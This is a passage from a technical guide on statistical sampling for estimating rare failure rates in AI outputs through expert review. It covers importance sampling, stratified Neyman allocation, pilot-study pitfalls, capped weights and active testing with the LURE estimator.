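In the running example, that probability is 0.08 for a flagged output and about 0.0002 for an unflagged one. The square roots are about 0.283 and 0.0142, so each flagged output should be about 20 times as likely to be drawn as an unflagged one. That would lower the standard error to 0.075 points. The even split makes flagged outputs 99 times as likely, which is too many, though it still beats random review comfortably. (When the judge only sorts outputs into groups, the square-root rule is nearly the same as Neyman allocation, the standard way of dividing a sample among groups.)

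The square root matters a great deal. Drawing in proportion to the failure probability itself, as Kossen and colleagues proposed doing with the expected loss, would send 400 reviews to the flagged group and 100 to the rest. The standard error would be 0.141 points, exactly the same as with random review. The two match whenever every output has some chance of failing and the draws are independent, because the sum Σ mᵢ/qᵢ then equals N times the expected number of failures under either plan. Drawing this way lowers the error from flagged failures but raises the error from unflagged ones, which are heavily weighted, by the same amount.

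Sawade and colleagues tested their method on a spam filter trained on older emails and applied to newer ones, where it was wrong about 2.5% of the time. Labelling 70 emails chosen using the filter's own probabilities estimated its error rate about as accurately as labelling 200 chosen at random. They repeated each evaluation 1,000 times, so the result is unlikely to be luck. But errors were 25 times as common as in the running example, and a classifier's probabilities may predict its errors better than a judge's score predicts a rare failure.

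### When the score is wrong

An importance sample can do worse than a random one if it gives some failures a very small chance of selection. Suppose the evaluators trust the judge almost completely and send the experts 490 flagged outputs and only 10 unflagged ones. Each unflagged output in the sample then has a weight of 9,900. In 99.8% of samples, the experts find no unflagged failure, and the estimate for the whole pool is about 80 failures. In the rest, they find one, and the estimate rises to nearly 10% of the pool. The estimate is still unbiased, but its standard error is 0.445 points, three times that of random review.

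Owen gives the example of a software project with ten tasks that should take 15 days. Task durations are random, and the aim is to estimate the chance that the project takes more than 70 days. Owen first made long durations more common by stretching all ten tasks fourfold, but one of the 10,000 simulated projects then carried 43% of the total weight. Stretching only the four tasks that determined the finishing date worked far better, reducing the variance about 1,200-fold compared with ordinary simulation. Both attempts oversampled delays, but the first also stretched tasks that had little effect on the finishing date.

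Sawade and colleagues found a similar failure with a naive Bayes classifier, a simple model that is often overconfident. The classifier was almost certain of some wrong answers, so their method rarely selected them, and random sampling gave better estimates. More recently, Marsigli and Lopez de Haro tried importance sampling with 50 labels on a breast cancer dataset where the score was poorly aligned with the errors. Its efficiency relative to random sampling, measured as a ratio of mean squared errors, was 0.92 ± 0.07, compared with 3.44 on a dataset of handwritten digits. The gain on the digits was much larger than the loss on the cancer data, but an evaluator who hasn't labelled anything yet can't be sure which kind of dataset they have.

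### Mixing in some random review

The simplest protection is to draw some of the sample at random from the whole pool. Hesterberg (1995), in *Weighted Average Importance Sampling and Defensive Mixture Distributions*, calls this a defensive mixture. With a share λ of the draws made uniformly, each output's chance becomes

λ/N + (1 − λ)qᵢ

An output's probability of being selected on each draw can't fall below λ/N, however low the judge's score, so no weight can exceed N/(nλ). In the running example, random review gives every output a weight of 200, and the limit is 200/λ. This limit also bounds the variance, which for rare failures is at most about 1/λ times that of random review. If half of the draws are uniform, the standard error is at most about 1.4 times that of random review, even with a useless judge.

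For the plan with 490 flagged reviews, a half-uniform mixture reduces the standard error from 0.445 to 0.090 points. A one-tenth-uniform mixture reduces it only to 0.184, which is still higher than with random review.

The protection adds little error when the original plan was good. Hesterberg simulated an event with a 1% chance, using 40 draws each time. Random draws gave a root mean squared error of about 1.57 percentage points, and draws concentrated on the rare event gave 0.26. Making a tenth of the draws ordinary raised the error to 0.27, and making half of them ordinary raised it to 0.36. Hesterberg generally makes between 0.1 and 0.5 of the draws ordinary, with a larger share for difficult problems in which the sampling plan is likely to be wrong. If nobody has tested the judge on rare failures, a share near 0.5 seems appropriate.

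A fixed mixture limits the damage but can still do worse than random review. Li, Zrnic and Candès (2025), in *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference*, choose the mixture based on the quality of the uncertainty scores, so that their estimator is never worse than uniform sampling. Marchant and Rubinstein (2020), in *Needle in a Haystack*, instead revise the sampling probabilities as labels come in, because a fixed plan can leave an evaluator stuck with a poor choice.

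Uniform draws also help when the same reviews are used to estimate several quantities. In Hesterberg's example, a plan that reduced the variance for the rare event by a factor of 37 increased the variance for the overall average by a factor of 1,433. The even split has a milder version of this problem. Suppose the experts also record a second fault, such as an unhelpful answer, that occurs in 10% of both flagged and unflagged outputs. The standard error of its estimated rate would be about 1.9 percentage points with the even split and 1.3 with random review.

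A common diagnostic, the effective sample size, measures this second kind of precision. It is the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of the squared weights, which comes to 255 for the even split. The 500 reviews give about as much precision as 255 random ones for the unrelated fault, and about as much as 1,200 for the failures that the judge helps to find. Owen notes that the formula treats the weights as unconnected to the values. Here they are connected by design, so a low effective sample size does not prove that a sample measures rare failures poorly.

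### Self-normalised weights

Some evaluators divide by the sum of the weights in the sample instead of by N:

estimated failure rate = (sum of wᵢyᵢ)/(sum of wᵢ)

Survey statisticians call this the Hájek estimator, and *Comparing the Horvitz-Thompson estimator and Hajek estimator* (2025) gives both formulas. It is useful when we know the sampling probabilities only up to a constant factor, because the factor cancels. It also keeps the estimated rate between 0 and 1. It has a small bias, which shrinks as the sample grows.

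Self-normalising makes no difference in the even split, because the weights always add up to 250 × 4 + 250 × 396 = 100,000. When the number of draws from each group varies by chance, the denominator varies too, which usually adds noise for rare failures. In Hesterberg's simulation of the 1% event, self-normalising raised the root mean squared error of the concentrated plan from 0.26 points to about 2.03, worse than random sampling. When a tenth of the draws were ordinary random draws, the error was 0.49 points with self-normalising and 0.27 with plain weights. Hesterberg recommends plain weights for small probabilities.

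The choice of weights also changes the best sampling plan. Sawade and colleagues proved their result for self-normalised weights, for which the loss in the square-root rule is measured relative to the average loss. The rule above follows from the same proof with that average set to zero.

### Is a little bias worth it?

The noise in the even split comes from the weight of 396, so capping that weight would reduce the noise. In *Truncated Importance Sampling*, Ionides (2008) replaced every weight above a chosen limit with the limit itself and showed that this can lower the mean squared error.

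Suppose we cap the weights at 100. Flagged failures still count as 4, but an unflagged failure now counts as 100 instead of 396. On average the 20 unflagged failures contribute only 20 × 100/396, or about 5, so the estimate loses 15 failures. The variance from the unflagged group falls by a factor of (396/100)², from 7,918 to about 505. Adding the squared bias gives

mean squared error ≈ 294 + 505 + 15² ≈ 1,020

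The square root is about 32 failures, or 0.032 points, compared with 0.091 points for the full weights. By this measure, the biased estimate is nearly three times as accurate as the one using full weights.

Reviewing only flagged outputs does even better. With all 500 reviews in the flagged group, the variance is 80 × 920/500, or about 147, and the bias comes from the 20 failures the estimate misses. The mean squared error is therefore 147 + 20² ≈ 547, and its square root is about 23 failures, or 0.023 points.

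These methods lie on a single scale, from no cap to a cap of zero. *Robust Importance Sampling with Adaptive Winsorization* (2018) explains that having no cap gives zero bias and the most variance, while a cap of zero makes the estimate always zero. If failures are rare enough, even an estimate of zero can have a lower mean squared error than an estimate from an unbiased sample, as it did against 500 random reviews.

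But we calculated these errors from the true number of unflagged failures, which is what the review is supposed to find out. The table compares the running example with a second pool in which the judge missed 200 failures instead of 20, for a total of 280.

| Method (500 reviews) | Average failures lost, 20 unflagged | Root mean squared error | Average failures lost, 200 unflagged | Root mean squared error |
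|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random review | 0 | 0.141 points | 0 | 0.236 points |
| Even split, full weights | 0 | 0.091 points | 0 | 0.282 points |
| Even split, weights capped at 100 | 15 | 0.032 points | 150 | 0.166 points |
| Flagged outputs only | 20 | 0.023 points | 200 | 0.200 points |

In the second pool, the capped estimate falls short of the 280 failures by about 150 on average. Flagged-only review reports about 80 failures in both pools, though one has almost three times as many as the other. The reviewers would have little chance of noticing the difference. With 250 unflagged reviews, they find no unflagged failures in about 95% of samples from the first pool and 60% of samples from the second, and those samples look the same whichever pool they came from.

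The biased methods still have the lower mean squared error in the second pool, because 500 reviews are too few for the full weights to give a stable estimate. Mean squared error alone therefore gives no reason to reject them. The problem is that their error consistently makes the model look safer, and it grows with the number of failures the judge misses. An evaluator who reports a root mean squared error of 0.023 points is assuming that the judge misses few failures.

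The unbiased estimate also compares better as the number of reviews grows, because flagged-only review always misses the same 20 failures. If the experts read all 1,000 flagged outputs and about 5,000 unflagged ones, the standard error of the weighted estimate falls to 0.020 points, the same size as the bias from missing those 20 failures, and more reviews reduce it further.

Ionides avoids a permanent bias by raising the cap as the sample grows. The general recommendation is a cap of √n, in units where random review gives every item a weight of 1. For 500 reviews that is about 22, or about 4,500 in the units used here. This cap would leave the weights in the even split unchanged and reduce only extreme weights, such as the 9,900 in the plan with 10 unflagged reviews. A cap of 100, half the weight an output has in an ordinary random sample, is far lower than this rule supports.

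Ionides also proposed choosing the cap from the sample itself, by estimating the bias and variance for each possible cap. This method works badly when failures are rare. If the experts find no unflagged failures, the estimated bias is zero for every cap from 4 upwards, so we can't use the sample to tell a harmless cap from one that would hide most of the failures.

Evaluators who do cap their weights should therefore set the cap before the review starts and also report the uncapped estimate. Otherwise, a developer who finds one failure among the unflagged outputs could then choose a cap of 100 and cut the estimate from about 476 failures to 180.

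## How should reviews be divided among groups of outputs?

The even split of 500 reviews, with 250 for flagged outputs and 250 for the rest, gave a standard error of 0.091 percentage points. That split was arbitrary, and the error depends heavily on how many reviews each group gets. The best division gives most of the reviews to outputs that the judge did not flag.

### The stratified estimator

A stratum is a group of outputs that we sample separately from the others. Every output belongs to exactly one stratum, and we know how many outputs each stratum contains. The running example has two strata, but a judge that gives numerical scores could sort the pool into ten or more.

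Suppose stratum h contains Nₕ outputs and experts review nₕ of them, drawn at random. The estimated number of failures in the pool is

F̂ = sum over strata of Nₕ × (failures found in stratum h)/nₕ

This is the Horvitz-Thompson estimator with a weight of Nₕ/nₕ for every reviewed output in stratum h. It is unbiased if every stratum gets at least one review and we fix the numbers nₕ before seeing any labels.

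Let Sₕ be the standard deviation of the labels in stratum h. For pass-or-fail labels it is √(pₕ(1 − pₕ)), where pₕ is the stratum's failure rate. With independent draws,

variance of F̂ = sum over strata of (NₕSₕ)²/nₕ

For samples that never repeat an output, the exact variance formula in *TS-Neyman* (Morikawa, Pervin and Kim, 2026) subtracts the sum of NₕSₕ². This sum is the same however we divide the reviews, so it doesn't affect the choice. In the running example it is about 94, while the variances below are in the thousands.

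### Equal, proportional and Neyman allocation

Equal allocation gives every stratum the same number of reviews. Proportional allocation divides reviews in proportion to stratum size, which here means reviewing 5 flagged outputs and 495 unflagged ones. Neyman allocation, which Jerzy Neyman published in 1934, minimises the variance.

We can derive it in the same way as the square-root rule for importance sampling, this time minimising the sum of (NₕSₕ)²/nₕ while the nₕ add up to n. With β again as the Lagrange multiplier,

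−(NₕSₕ)²/nₕ² + β = 0, so nₕ = NₕSₕ/√β

The number of reviews is therefore proportional to the stratum's size times its standard deviation. Choosing β so that the reviews add up to n gives

nₕ = n × NₕSₕ/(sum of NₕSₕ over all strata)

and the variance is then (sum of NₕSₕ)²/n.

In the running example, NₕSₕ is 1,000 × 0.271 = 271 for the flagged group and 99,000 × 0.01421 = 1,407 for the unflagged group. The flagged group accounts for 16% of the total, so it gets 81 reviews and the unflagged group gets 419.

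| Division of 500 reviews | Flagged | Unflagged | Standard error | Variance compared with random review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, ignoring the groups | about 5 | about 495 | 0.141 points | – |
| Proportional | 5 | 495 | 0.137 points | 1.07 times lower |
| Equal | 250 | 250 | 0.091 points | 2.4 times lower |
| Neyman | 81 | 419 | 0.075 points | 3.5 times lower |
| Nearly all flagged | 490 | 10 | 0.445 points | 10 times higher |

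The unflagged outputs need a substantial share of the reviews, even though a flagged output is about 400 times as likely to be a failure. When failures are rare, the standard deviation within a group grows only with the square root of its failure rate, so it is about 19 times as large in the flagged group, while the unflagged group is 99 times as big. A small error in the unflagged failure rate becomes a large error in the estimated total when multiplied by 99,000 outputs.

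Morikawa and colleagues show that an extra review in stratum h lowers the variance by (NₕSₕ)²/(nₕ(nₕ + 1)). Starting from the even split, reviewing one more flagged output lowers it by about 1.2, while reviewing one more unflagged output lowers it by about 32. Morikawa and colleagues also prove that starting with one review per stratum and adding each further review where it lowers the variance most gives the best possible division in whole numbers.

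Neyman's formula has minor practical problems. *Optimal two-phase sampling designs for generalized raking estimators with multiple parameters* (2025) points out that it can produce fractions and can assign a stratum more reviews than it has outputs. In the running example, the second problem would arise with a budget above about 6,200 reviews, because the flagged group's share would exceed its 1,000 outputs. Reviewers would then read every flagged output and use the remaining reviews on unflagged ones.

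Even the best division of 500 reviews gives a poor estimate. In about 92% of samples, the experts find no failures among the unflagged outputs, and the estimate is roughly 80 failures. When they find one, the estimate rises by 236. Reducing the standard error to 20% of the true rate takes about 5,700 reviews with Neyman allocation, compared with 20,000 with random sampling.

### The gain depends mainly on what the judge misses

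If the judge had again flagged 1,000 outputs but caught 99 of the 100 failures instead of 80, the unflagged group's NₕSₕ would drop from 1,407 to 315. The best division would then be close to an even split. With that division, the variance would fall by a further factor of 7.5, and the standard error would be 0.027 points.

Removing false alarms helps much less. A judge that flagged the same 80 failures and nothing else would reduce the variance by a factor of only 1.4, because it would still miss 20 failures.

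When failures are rare and nearly all outputs are unflagged, dividing the pool into flagged and unflagged outputs can lower the variance by at most a factor of F/M, where F is the number of failures in the pool and M is the number the judge misses. This is because random review has a variance of about FN/n, and the unflagged group alone contributes at least MN/n to the variance of the stratified estimate. In the running example the limit is 5, and Neyman allocation achieves 3.5.

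More strata can raise the limit if the judge's scores help distinguish the failures it missed from the other unflagged outputs. Suppose 9,900 unflagged outputs had borderline scores and contained 15 of the 20 missed failures. Treating them as a third stratum would lower the standard error from 0.075 to 0.059 points, with about 102 reviews for flagged outputs, 146 for borderline ones and 252 for the rest.

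Fogliato and colleagues recommend forming the groups by predicting how well the model did on each item, then using the k-means clustering algorithm to group items with similar predictions. If the predictions are accurate, this grouping minimises the variance under proportional allocation.

### When proportional allocation is good enough

Several evaluations of AI models have found it hard to improve on proportional allocation. It doesn't require estimating standard deviations, and when the strata are large, its estimates never have higher variance than those from random review. In their 2024 tests of image classifiers, Fogliato and colleagues found that it cut the number of labels needed about tenfold on CIFAR-10 and fivefold on Stanford Cars, but did not reduce the number on a third dataset. Neyman allocation, with standard deviations estimated from predicted accuracy, was sometimes worse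 than random review, so they recommended proportional allocation by default.

Equal allocation can be less accurate than random review when some strata are tiny. Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, sorted GPT-5.5's answers to a multiple-choice benchmark by the model's stated confidence. With 200 labels, the typical error in its estimated accuracy was 4.56 percentage points under equal allocation, 2.46 under proportional allocation and 2.41 under Neyman allocation with the true standard deviations. Random review would have had an error of about 2.8 points. Equal allocation used many of its labels on confidence levels the model rarely reported.

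In the running example, by contrast, equal allocation does much better than proportional allocation because the small stratum of flagged outputs contains most of the failures. Proportional allocation gives that stratum only five reviews, which is far too few to measure an 8% failure rate. About two-thirds of the time, none of the five reviewed outputs is a failure.

The difference comes from how rare the failures are. GPT-5.5 was wrong on about 19% of the questions. When failure rates range from 10% to 50%, standard deviations range only from 0.3 to 0.5, so Neyman and proportional allocation are nearly the same. When one stratum fails 8% of the time and another 0.02%, the standard deviations differ 19-fold. In less extreme cases, the gain can be modest. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) considers two strata, one where a judge predicts human ratings well and one where it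 predicts them poorly, and finds that reviewing them at different rates saves at most 12.9% of the human reviews.

### When some reviews cost more

If a review in stratum h costs cₕ, the reviews must satisfy n₁c₁ + n₂c₂ + … = C, where C is now the expert budget. Repeating the derivation with this constraint gives

−(NₕSₕ)²/nₕ² + βcₕ = 0, so nₕ is proportional to NₕSₕ/√cₕ

A stratum whose reviews cost four times as much therefore gets half as many reviews as it otherwise would.

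Suppose a flagged output takes four hours to review, an unflagged one takes half an hour, and the experts have 250 hours. The rule gives 22 flagged reviews and 324 unflagged ones, with a standard error of 0.097 points. Keeping the original 81-to-419 ratio would allow 38 flagged reviews and 196 unflagged ones, with a standard error of 0.110 points.

### The pilot trap

Neyman's rule requires each stratum's standard deviation, which depends on the failure rate that the review is supposed to measure. Evaluators commonly run a pilot in which experts review a few outputs from each stratum, then use the results to estimate the standard deviations and divide the remaining reviews. This usually works poorly when failures are rare.

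Suppose the experts start with a pilot of 50 outputs from each group. They have a 99% chance of finding no failures in the unflagged group. That group's estimated standard deviation is then zero, so the formula assigns all 400 remaining reviews to the flagged group. The evaluators report about 80 failures, as they would if only flagged outputs had been reviewed. In most of the other cases, the pilot contains one unflagged failure, which suggests a failure rate of 2%, about 100 times the true one. The formula then assigns about 392 of the 400 reviews to the unflagged group.

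Reusing the pilot labels in the final estimate also biases it downward. In a fixed sample of 50 unflagged outputs, each failure found would count as 1,980 failures in the unflagged group. But a failure in the pilot triggers hundreds more unflagged reviews, which reduce its weight to about 224. If the pilot finds no unflagged failures, no more unflagged outputs are reviewed and the estimate for that group is zero. Averaged over all possible samples, the estimate for the unflagged group is about 2.4 failures, while the true number is 20.

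Morikawa and colleagues simulated a pool of 100,000 items in five strata, with error rates from 2% to 35%. Dividing the reviews according to a small pilot produced a mean squared error between 3.8 and 37.9 times that of the best division, depending on the budget. With equal allocation, this ratio never exceeded 1.5.

The same pattern appeared in estimates of how often a classifier misjudged online comments. With 100 labels, the pilot method's error was 1.3 times that of the best division, and with 2,000 labels it was 15.7 times. The gap grows with the budget because the extra labels never reach a stratum where the pilot found no misjudgments. The uncertainty there stays the same while the best division's error keeps falling.

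Small pilots can mislead even when no estimate is zero. In *On the Performance of the Neyman Allocation with Small Pilots*, Cai and Rafi (2022) studied experiments that compare a treatment group with a control group. With a pilot of 20 people and normally distributed outcomes, Neyman allocation did worse than an even split unless one group's standard deviation was at least 1.43 times the other's. Pilots are even less reliable when outcomes have high kurtosis, meaning rare extreme values account for much of the variance. A normal distribution has a kurtosis of 3, while pass-or-fail labels with a 0.02% failure rate have a kurtosis of about 5,000.

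### Choosing the numbers without a reliable pilot

A rough guess at how many failures the judge misses often works better than a small pilot, because the variance changes slowly near the best division. Suppose the judge misses 20 failures, but evaluators guess 100 from past experience. They would review 40 flagged outputs and 460 unflagged ones, and the standard error would be 0.078 points, compared with 0.075 under the best division. If they guessed 4, they would review 151 flagged outputs and 349 unflagged ones, and the standard error would be almost the same. Evaluators without past experience can use an upper limit on the failure rate among unflagged outputs, which is safer than assuming a rate of zero because a pilot finds no failures among them.

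A judge's own confidence is a riskier basis for the guess. Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, tested this on 19 systems that answer questions and cite evidence. They replayed the evaluation with 250 human labels per system, dividing each system's answers into ten strata by an automatic score. Allocating the labels among strata according to the judge's confidence gave a lower mean squared error than proportional allocation for 13 of the systems. Across all 19, the error ranged from 49.5% lower to 71.7% higher than with proportional allocation.

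In the worst case, the judge was almost certain that the evidence supported every answer in the top stratum, so the formula cut that stratum from 25 labels to 5, although people had found that only 77% of those answers were supported. This is a serious concern for safety evaluations, where a judge may be just as confident about the failures it misses. Liu, Zou and colleagues also found that making the judges' probabilities more extreme raised the error in 26 of 27 comparisons, while making them less extreme lowered it in 20.

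A floor on the number of reviews in each stratum limits the harm from a bad guess. For example, evaluators could divide half of the reviews proportionally and the other half by Neyman's formula. If the formula wrongly assigned the whole second half to flagged outputs, the experts would still review about 248 unflagged ones, and the standard error would be 0.091 points. Morikawa and colleagues recommend floors because minimising the error of a single overall average can leave very few reviews for groups that matter for fairness or safety.

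Choi and colleagues smooth the pilot results by adding a small made-up count, which keeps the estimated standard deviations above zero. Suppose a pilot on an earlier, similar pool found 4 failures in 50 flagged outputs and none in 50 unflagged ones. Adding half a failure and half an acceptable output to each group gives estimated rates of about 8.8% and 1%. Neyman's formula would then assign 14 of the 500 reviews to flagged outputs and 486 to the rest, for a standard error of 0.097 percentage points. This allocation is cautious, but much better than random review. Because the pilot came from another pool, the allocation doesn't depend on labels in the new sample, so the estimate remains unbiased.

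Evaluators who must run the pilot on the same pool can still avoid bias. In one method that Liu, Zou and colleagues tested, the pilot labels count only for the outputs that received them, and a second random sample represents everything else in the stratum. Every stratum must receive some second-stage reviews. The method also uses labels less efficiently than a simple average of all the labels, with a mean squared error about 19% higher under proportional allocation.

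Their results also suggest giving a small pilot only limited influence. When they pooled all the labels, dividing the second stage according to the pilot did worse on all 19 systems than dividing it according to the judge's confidence. Averaging the two sets of numbers did better on 17, but the usual 95% confidence intervals then contained the true value only 88% to 94% of the time, depending on the system.

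A sequential method can update the division after every review. Morikawa and colleagues propose one that keeps a range of plausible standard deviations for each stratum. Before each review, it draws one value from each range and picks the stratum where an extra label would help most if those values were true. Strata with few labels have wide ranges, so the method keeps returning to them. In the five-stratum simulation, its mean squared error stayed within about 15% of the best division's.

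However, the lowest error rate in that simulation was 2%. In the running example, even 419 unflagged reviews usually contain no failures. The plausible range would then depend mostly on the evaluators' starting assumption, so this method also needs a sensible guess. And it requires the labels one at a time, which is awkward when an outside firm reviews outputs in batches.

### Strata from semantic entropy

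Evaluators can also form strata without a judge, by measuring how much a model's answers vary. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation*, have a smaller, cheaper model answer each test question ten times. They group the answers by meaning and calculate the semantic entropy:

semantic entropy = −(sum over meanings of s × log s)

where s is the share of the answers that have a given meaning. If all ten answers agree, the entropy is zero. It rises as the answers scatter, which suggests that the question is hard and that the larger model under test may also get it wrong.

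Questions with zero entropy form one stratum, and the rest form four strata of equal size. The number of labels in each stratum is

nₕ proportional to Nₕ × (√(aₕ(1 − aₕ)) + 0.75)

where aₕ is the average share of answers that agree with the most common one. The square root stands in for the unknown standard deviation, and the 0.75 prevents a stratum from losing its labels when the small model always agrees with itself.

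This is a heavily smoothed version of Neyman's rule. The square root can't exceed 0.5, so no question can be more than 1.67 times as likely to receive a label as another, apart from rounding. Adding the same offset to the true standard deviations in the running example would send only 7 of the 500 reviews to flagged outputs. The standard error would be 0.121 points, which is closer to the standard error under proportional allocation than to the one under Neyman's rule.

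The method did well on the paper's benchmarks, which cover general knowledge, graduate-level science and questions about images. With 70 labels, its mean squared error was up to 28% lower than that of random sampling. Across four pairs of models, it needed 15% to 28% fewer labels than random sampling for the same precision, or 22.9% fewer on average. On the science benchmark, for example, it needed 22 labels to match the precision of random sampling with 30.

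On one benchmark, about half of the new rule's gain over random sampling came from the strata and the rest from how it divided labels among them. Averaged over five budgets, proportional allocation across the same strata had 91.4% of the mean squared error of random sampling, the new rule had 83.7%, and Neyman allocation with the true standard deviations, which is the optimum, had 82.8%. Differences of a few points are hard to interpret because the new rule appeared to beat this optimum by five points at 100 labels, probably due to noise in the simulations.

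These benchmarks differ from expert review of rare failures in two ways. Wrong answers are common enough for 70 labels to include several, whereas 70 random reviews in the running example would contain a failure only about 7% of the time. The answers are also easy to check, because a program can extract each one and compare it with an answer key. Liu and colleagues tested only such questions and say that open-ended text remains difficult. Semantic entropy can also miss errors that the small model repeats. If the model gives the same wrong answer ten times, the question goes into the stratum that looks safest.

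### Importance sampling within strata

So far, every output in a stratum has had the same chance of review. Stratified importance sampling fixes the number of reviews in each stratum but favours likely failures within it. Marsigli and Lopez de Haro adapted this older simulation technique to monitoring deployed classifiers. Let qᵢ be the chance that one draw from a stratum picks output i, with the chances adding up to 1 within each stratum. The estimated number of failures is

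F̂ = sum over strata of (1/nₕ) × (sum of yᵢ/qᵢ over the nₕ draws)

where yᵢ is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. This applies the Hansen-Hurwitz estimator to each stratum and adds up the results. Marsigli and Lopez de Haro use proportional allocation, on the grounds that estimating the standard deviations would itself take too many labels.

Their method beats ordinary stratified sampling if weighting lowers the average variance within strata, with each stratum counted by its size. The variance may rise in some strata if it falls enough in others. Compared with plain importance sampling, fixing the number of reviews in each stratum removes the chance variation in how many each one gets. But with proportional allocation, a high-risk stratum may get fewer reviews than it would if the scores alone decided. Stratifying helps if the benefit of fixing the numbers outweighs the harm from this shift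 in reviews.

The tests covered six datasets with error rates from 0.44% to 18.9%. Each method's efficiency was the mean squared error of random sampling divided by that of the method.

| Dataset and labels | Error rate | Stratified | Importance | Both combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company data, 500 | 0.44% | 2.57 | 4.18 | 6.32 |
| MNIST digits, 100 | 0.99% | 0.95 | 7.84 | 8.97 |
| Breast cancer, 50 | 2.46% | 1.24 | 0.92 | 1.65 |
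| Handwritten digits, 80 | 3.78% | not reported | 3.44 | 2.20 |
| CIFAR-10 images, 750 | 18.83% | 1.21 | 1.62 | 1.59 |
| Credit default, 500 | 18.88% | 1.11 | 1.02 | 1.42 |

The largest gain in the table is about ninefold, on MNIST, a standard set of images of handwritten digits. Nearly all of it came from importance sampling, because sorting the images by predicted digit did not help on its own. Even so, with 100 labels, the estimate's typical error was about 0.33 percentage points, a third of the error rate being estimated.

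The company data come closest to the rare-failure problem. With 500 labels, the combined method was clearly better than stratified sampling and probably better than importance sampling, whose result was less certain. With 2,500 labels, importance sampling was more efficient than the combined method, at 4.86 against 4.53, but the difference could be due to chance. The same is true of CIFAR-10. Plain importance sampling had its clearest advantage on the other set of handwritten digits, where the gap was still only about twice its standard error.

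These gains may also be larger than an evaluator should expect. Marsigli and Lopez de Haro tried several ways of forming the strata and several strengths of weighting, and the best settings differed between datasets. They could compare the settings because they already had every label, whereas an evaluator with a budget of 500 reviews has to choose the strata and weights before seeing any labels.

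## Does it help to let a model choose the reviews?

In the sampling plans so far, the judge scored the pool once, and the evaluators fixed each output's chance of review before the experts began. In active testing, a model predicts which outputs will fail, the experts review a sample that favours those outputs, and the evaluator corrects the estimate for the uneven sampling. In many versions, the model also revises its predictions as verdicts arrive, since each verdict is evidence about where other failures lie. Active testing has often needed fewer labels than random sampling on classification benchmarks. It has worked less well on longer generated answers, and few studies have tested it on rare failures.

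### How active testing works

Kossen and colleagues introduced the method in its present form in 2021. The model under test is the target. A second model, the surrogate, predicts the label of each item. Applied to expert review, the procedure is:

1. The surrogate gives every unreviewed output a probability of being a failure.
2. An acquisition rule turns these probabilities into chances of selection that add up to 1.
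3. The evaluator draws one output, records the chance it had, and sends it to an expert.
4. The surrogate trains on the expert's verdict and predicts again. Some versions skip this step.
5. When the review budget runs out, an estimator weights each verdict to correct for the uneven chances.

Kossen and colleagues' acquisition rule draws items in proportion to their predicted loss. When estimating accuracy, the predicted loss is the surrogate's probability that the target's answer is wrong, so an output with an 8% predicted chance of failure is eight times as likely to be drawn as one with 1%. The square-root rule described earlier is better for uncertain pass-or-fail labels, but the two rules agree when the surrogate is certain of every label. With a perfect surrogate, one review would be enough. In the running example, each of the 100 failures would have a 1/100 chance of selection and every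 other output would have none, so the first draw would be a failure, and its weight would make the estimate exactly 0.1%.

Real surrogates make mistakes, so Kossen and colleagues never let an item's chance of being chosen fall below a fifth of what it would be under random sampling. They also advise against using the target as its own surrogate, because its predictions always match the answers being checked. In one test, they trained an image classifier on only 250 pictures of clothing. Choosing test images by the classifier's own uncertainty gave worse estimates than choosing at random. The best surrogate was a random forest, a much simpler kind of model that makes different mistakes.

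On a harder set of images, a classifier's own uncertainty underestimated the loss from some confident mistakes by several orders of magnitude. An ensemble, which averages the predictions of several separately trained copies, caught most of those mistakes. With ensembles as surrogates, active testing needed about a quarter as many labels as random sampling on the two easier image sets, where the classifiers were wrong 6% to 8% of the time. It needed about half as many on the hardest set, where they were wrong about 21% of the time.

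### The LURE estimator

Ordinary importance weights assume that every draw comes from the same pool with the same selection probabilities. In active testing, an output leaves the pool once an expert has reviewed it, and the probabilities can change after every verdict. *On Statistical Bias In Active Learning* (Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth, 2021) derives weights that account for both changes.

Let ℓₘ be the loss from the m-th output reviewed (1 for a failure, 0 otherwise), and let qₘ be the chance that output had on that draw. Averaged over everything the draw could have picked, ℓₘ/(Nqₘ) equals the unreviewed outputs' contribution to the failure rate. The evaluator already knows the contribution of the reviewed outputs, so adding it gives an unbiased estimate for the whole pool:

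aₘ = ℓₘ/(Nqₘ) + (ℓ₁ + … + ℓₘ₋₁)/N

A plain average of these estimates over the n draws is also unbiased, but it gives early reviews too much influence. Even if every draw were purely random, the first output would count for more than the last. The levelled unbiased risk estimator, or LURE, gives later draws more weight in the average, by just enough to remove this imbalance. The result simplifies to

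estimated failure rate = (1/n) × sum of vₘℓₘ

vₘ = 1 + (N − n)/(N − m) × (1/((N − m + 1)qₘ) − 1)

At the m-th draw, N − m + 1 outputs remain, so the chosen output was (N − m + 1)qₘ times as likely to be drawn as under random sampling. A ratio of 1 gives a weight of 1, and a ratio of 4 gives a weight of about a quarter if the pool is large. The factor (N − n)/(N − m) shrinks the correction as the sample covers more of the pool, because a nearly complete review needs little correction.

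A small example shows how the weights correct the estimate. Suppose one of four outputs is a failure and the experts review two. The surrogate makes the failure twice as likely to be drawn as each of the others, so it has a 0.4 chance of being drawn first. In that case, its weight is 0.75 and the estimated failure rate is 37.5%. The failure has a 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 chance of being drawn second, with a weight of 2/3 and an estimate of 33.3%. Otherwise the estimate is zero. The average estimate is 0.4 × 37.5% + 0.3 × 33.3% = 25%, which is the true rate. Without weights, the share of failures among the reviewed outputs would average 35%.

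A verdict's weight depends only on the chance that its output would be selected for review at the time of the draw, so later findings can't change the weight. This avoids the downward bias that came from reusing pilot labels.

Like the earlier estimators, LURE requires that every unreviewed output have some chance of selection. Many selection methods from machine learning break this condition because they always take the top-ranked item. Farquhar and colleagues point out that these methods can meet it by making a fixed share of the draws at random, as in a defensive mixture.

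### A surrogate that never learns from the review

Retraining after every label is impractical when the surrogate is a large language model. In *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models*, Berrada, Kossen and colleagues (2025) therefore put up to 50 labelled examples in the surrogate's prompt and did not update it afterwards. The target models were Llama 2 7B, Llama 2 70B and Gemma 3 4B. They classified sentences from film reviews, financial news and an extremist forum, and answered multiple-choice questions from the MMLU benchmark. The pools held 2,200 to 10,000 items, and the budgets allowed up to 400 labels.

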